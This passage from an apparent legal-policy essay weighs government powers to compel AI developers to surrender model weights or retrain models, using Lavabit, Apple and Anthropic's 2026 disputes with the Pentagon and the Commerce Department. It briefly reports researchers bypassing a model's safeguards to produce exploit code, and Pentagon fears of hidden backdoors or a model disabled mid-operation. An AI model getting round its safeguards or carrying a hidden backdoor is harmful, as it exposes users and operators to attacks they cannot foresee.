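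The speech argument is much weaker against a demand for the weights, since copying a file does not make the developer create anything. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and others have based a similar argument on the model's outputs instead of its training. Özden notes that this argument is weaker if the government runs the model itself, because the outputs are then arguably no longer the company's speech. The Pentagon could then perhaps use the DPA to make Anthropic retrain Claude and hand over the weights.

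A developer trying to protect its weights would do better to argue that they are property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged a law letting the Environmental Protection Agency use and disclose test data it had submitted to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. If the law promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data, breaking that promise could be a taking. But the Court would not block the law, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

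Weights that a developer keeps secret would very probably qualify as a trade secret. The ruling would then entitle the developer to money but would not let it keep the weights to itself. Money might be enough for a company worried mainly about its investment, although the only other copy of a leading model would be very hard to price. If a company thinks its model is dangerous, payment would not address that danger. The government would also still need a law that authorizes the taking. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because no law authorized it.

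### Laws that name the code or the weights

Congress could avoid most of these arguments by writing a law about AI models, as the European Union has done. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through technical interfaces or other means, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For some high-risk systems, Annex VII also lets outside assessors examine the trained model's parameters (its weights) if other checks have proved insufficient. These powers to inspect a model don't entitle a government to use it for its own purposes.

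The United States has mostly asked for information or relied on consent. In 2023 an executive order by President Biden used a different part of the DPA, Title VII, to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and weights. President Trump later revoked the order. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a 2026 executive order that rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models before release.

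The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, would go much further. It would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They could not deploy a model or release it as open source without complying. The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, two hundred times what Judge Hilton imposed on Lavabit.

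If a law explicitly covered model weights, developers could not repeat Lavabit's "elephants in mouseholes" argument that Congress does not grant sweeping powers through vague or minor provisions. They might also find it harder to get compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Court found no taking of data that the company submitted after Congress had specified how the agency could use it, because Monsanto knew those terms when it applied for permission to sell its pesticides. The government could make the same argument about a developer that released its model knowing the law's terms.

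## Closing or withdrawing a service instead of complying

A company facing a government demand may be able to close, suspend or withdraw a service instead of operating it on the government's terms. How much the company gains by doing this depends on whether it acts before or after handing anything over, and on whether the government needs the service to keep running.

### Leaving early, or leaving one country

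Silent Circle, which sold encrypted phone and text services, pre-emptively closed its email service, Silent Mail, on 8 August 2013, hours after Lavabit went offline. Boing Boing's *Lavabit competitor Silent Circle shuts down its secure email service, destroys servers* reprinted the letter in which its technology chief, Jon Callas, told customers that the company had received no subpoenas or warrants, "and this is why we are acting now". Silent Circle could not listen to its customers' calls, but in theory it could read their email, so a court might one day force it to. Its chief executive, Michael Janke, expected a government demand because of the service's high-profile users, according to Engadget's *Silent Circle follows Lavabit's example, shuts down its secure email service* (2013).

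By closing its email service this early and reportedly destroying the servers, Silent Circle protected the mail its customers had already sent and any they might have sent later. It could stay in business without email because its phone and text products continued.

Apple withdrew only one feature, and only in Britain. In February 2025 it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users there, after press reports that the British government had secretly ordered it to open up customers' encrypted backups. The feature encrypts data stored in iCloud so that even Apple can't read it. Customers elsewhere kept it, and Apple did not have to build a way around its own encryption. But without the feature, Apple can read British customers' backups and hand them over under an ordinary warrant, so the government got much of what it wanted in Britain. In August 2025 US officials announced that Britain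 had dropped the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new one covering only British users. Apple had not restored the feature by the end of 2025.

### What Levison gained by closing

Levison closed Lavabit only after surrendering its keys. The closure stopped his customers from sending more mail or passwords through a channel that the FBI could read. It also stopped the FBI from getting new data on Snowden, nearly three weeks before its sixty-day order was due to expire.

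Closing Lavabit could not get the keys back. The FBI might also have been able to use them to decrypt any traffic it had kept from what its device captured in July. It probably had not kept much, because the appeals court later described the data from the six weeks before the handover as lost.

The shutdown also hurt customers, some of whom lost access to email that they had nowhere else, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out. A reader calling himself Nick P argued in the comments under Schneier (2013), *Lavabit E-Mail Service Shut Down*, that most customers had more to fear from criminals, foreign governments and prying email companies than from the FBI. Lavabit had protected them against all of these, so he thought it should have stayed open with a clear warning that US authorities could obtain messages. He was probably right about most customers' risks. But the court had forbidden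 Levison to reveal the handover, and a general warning would not have told customers that the government already had the keys to their traffic.

Levison gave up his business, and Elmer-DeWitt reported that a prosecutor later told Levison's lawyer that surrendering the key while shutting down had nearly landed Levison in jail. This account is secondhand, and prosecutors never charged him. Their anger is understandable, since the fine had finally got them usable keys and a day later there was no new traffic to decrypt. Still, Levison could fairly argue that a duty to help with surveillance of a customer did not require him to stay in business so that the surveillance could continue.

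### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's exit in February 2026 was a refusal to sell. US defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The terms had always barred the Pentagon from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

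According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline on 24 February, telling it to agree by 5 p.m. on the 27th. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

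Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this. He also thought current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. He noted that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to, and to keep the models available for as long as required.

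The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth announced the designation, barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The government was therefore dropping Anthropic as a supplier while forbidding it to leave early. Amodei had already offered to keep providing service, so no court had to decide whether the government could have forced the company to do so.

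Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's official reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and had demanded an approval role in operations. Michael later said that in a December meeting the company had told the Pentagon it would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of its two restrictions. If that is accurate, the Pentagon's objection was reasonable, because no military wants to ask a supplier for permission during a battle. But that was a reason to buy from another company, which Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon could do.

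Two courts then reached opposite results. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made two designations under different statutes, which the company had to challenge separately.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then, undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. The government had backed away from its claim about backdoors and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that the administration had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the designation did not fit the statute, which Congress wrote to deal with sabotage by adversaries. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

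On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude in its systems was a security risk. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in that decision the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

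The judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon had good grounds for distrust, but the September ruling did not overturn Lin's, because it concerned a different statute. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

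After Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about being associated with the company. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It could not withdraw the models it had already delivered, because the limits on their use were only contractual.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

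In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for everyone, but this time to obey the government. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations working on cyberdefense. Three days later it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

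The order required Anthropic to exclude only foreign users, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. The law firm HSF Kramer put the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic could be sure of excluding every foreigner in that time only by cutting off all users.

The legal basis was uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the department was probably relying on export control rules, which let it impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. The rules fit model weights fairly well, because the weights are a technology that someone could send abroad. But people who use a chatbot never receive its weights, so a control on the weights alone would have reached only Anthropic's foreign employees. It is much less clear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House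 of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

The government and Anthropic also disputed the facts. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the order only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. Elizabeth Nolan Brown of the magazine Reason thought the order looked like retaliation for the company's refusal in February. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic.

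Anthropic complied while objecting, then negotiated instead of suing. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work with its evaluators, and a large allocation of computing power for testing.

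HSF Kramer concluded that negotiating may bring faster and better results than going to court. This may be good advice for a company losing sales every day, but Anthropic made substantial concessions to a government whose legal authority was doubtful, and no court ruled on whether the government could do it again. A customer, the legal technology company Legion, did sue to challenge the order after its Canadian teams lost access.

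The June order would be a poor guide to a demand for weights. It required Anthropic to withhold something, so suspending the service fully complied and went further than the government had asked. A company ordered to hand over its weights would still be disobeying the order after closing all its services. Anthropic could also restore access after the dispute, but it could not have taken back a copy of its weights.

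### Whether an AI developer could do what Levison did

Levison's closure of Lavabit frustrated the FBI because the agents wanted messages that Snowden had not yet sent, and the keys were of little further use once the service had no customers. But a model's weights would keep their value after the developer closed its chatbot. If the company went bankrupt, a court-appointed trustee would normally have to sell its assets to repay its creditors, and the government could be the buyer.

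Closing would work better against a demand for retraining, because retraining takes skilled people and time. In 2016, as Elmer-DeWitt noted, the *New York Times* reported that some of Apple's top encryption engineers had threatened to resist or quit if a court ordered them to disable the iPhone's security. A court can order a company to do a job, but it would struggle to keep particular employees working. That difficulty would matter less if the government also had the weights.

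A developer would have to destroy its weights to keep them from the government permanently, and doing so after a demand arrives is probably a crime. A daily fine could not bring the weights back, so a judge would probably consider criminal contempt instead of civil contempt. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying a record or object to obstruct a federal investigation or another matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. It covers destruction "in contemplation" of such a matter, so a developer that deleted its weights because it expected a demand might also face prosecution. Prosecutors would have to prove that the developer meant to obstruct the government.

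Even a lawful deletion would have to remove every copy of the model. Levison controlled Lavabit's servers, but AI developers depend on other companies to run their models. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When it supplies the Pentagon, the model goes to the department or a main contractor, and Anthropic can't shut it down afterwards. A cloud company may be able to run a model for the government without handing over the weights. But the government could send its demand to any company that held a copy, which might have much less reason to resist.

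Levison owned Lavabit and could close it when he liked, but the decision at Anthropic would not belong to one person. Schneier, a security expert who applauded Levison, wrote in 2013 that the heads of Facebook or Google would be fired if they tried the same thing. Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most boards because it is a public benefit corporation, so they may legally weigh a stated public purpose against profit. They would still have to answer to investors whose interests may differ from the company's. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, and findings by Amazon's researchers led to the June order.

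The developer's rivals might also supply what it had refused. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. One company's refusal may therefore change the military's supplier but not its capabilities. Yet having rivals also helps the developer in court, because the government can't easily argue that it needs one company's model when it can buy a similar one elsewhere.

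Refusing can still achieve something. Levison lost, but his resistance deprived the FBI of six weeks of data. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction within a month, and the government kept talking to it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract. By mid-April, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on Mythos, the company's new model. It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic owed to its refusal and how much to having a model the government wanted, but a company without such a model would probably have fared much worse.

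Anthropic could also make its case in public. It published its objections within hours of the June order, while Levison remained under at least a partial gag for almost three years. A demand for weights could come with a secrecy order, especially in a criminal or intelligence investigation, and the developer would then have to bargain without support from its customers or the press. Speaking out also has risks. In his memo, Michael counted Anthropic's public statements against the company.

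The developer's most credible threat is to withhold future models. A seized copy of Claude would not improve by itself, because Anthropic has to train a new model to replace each old one. AI is advancing so quickly that a government that seized the weights could soon have an outdated model and a developer unwilling to provide the next one. This gives the government a good reason to negotiate, unless a rival's next model is just as good.
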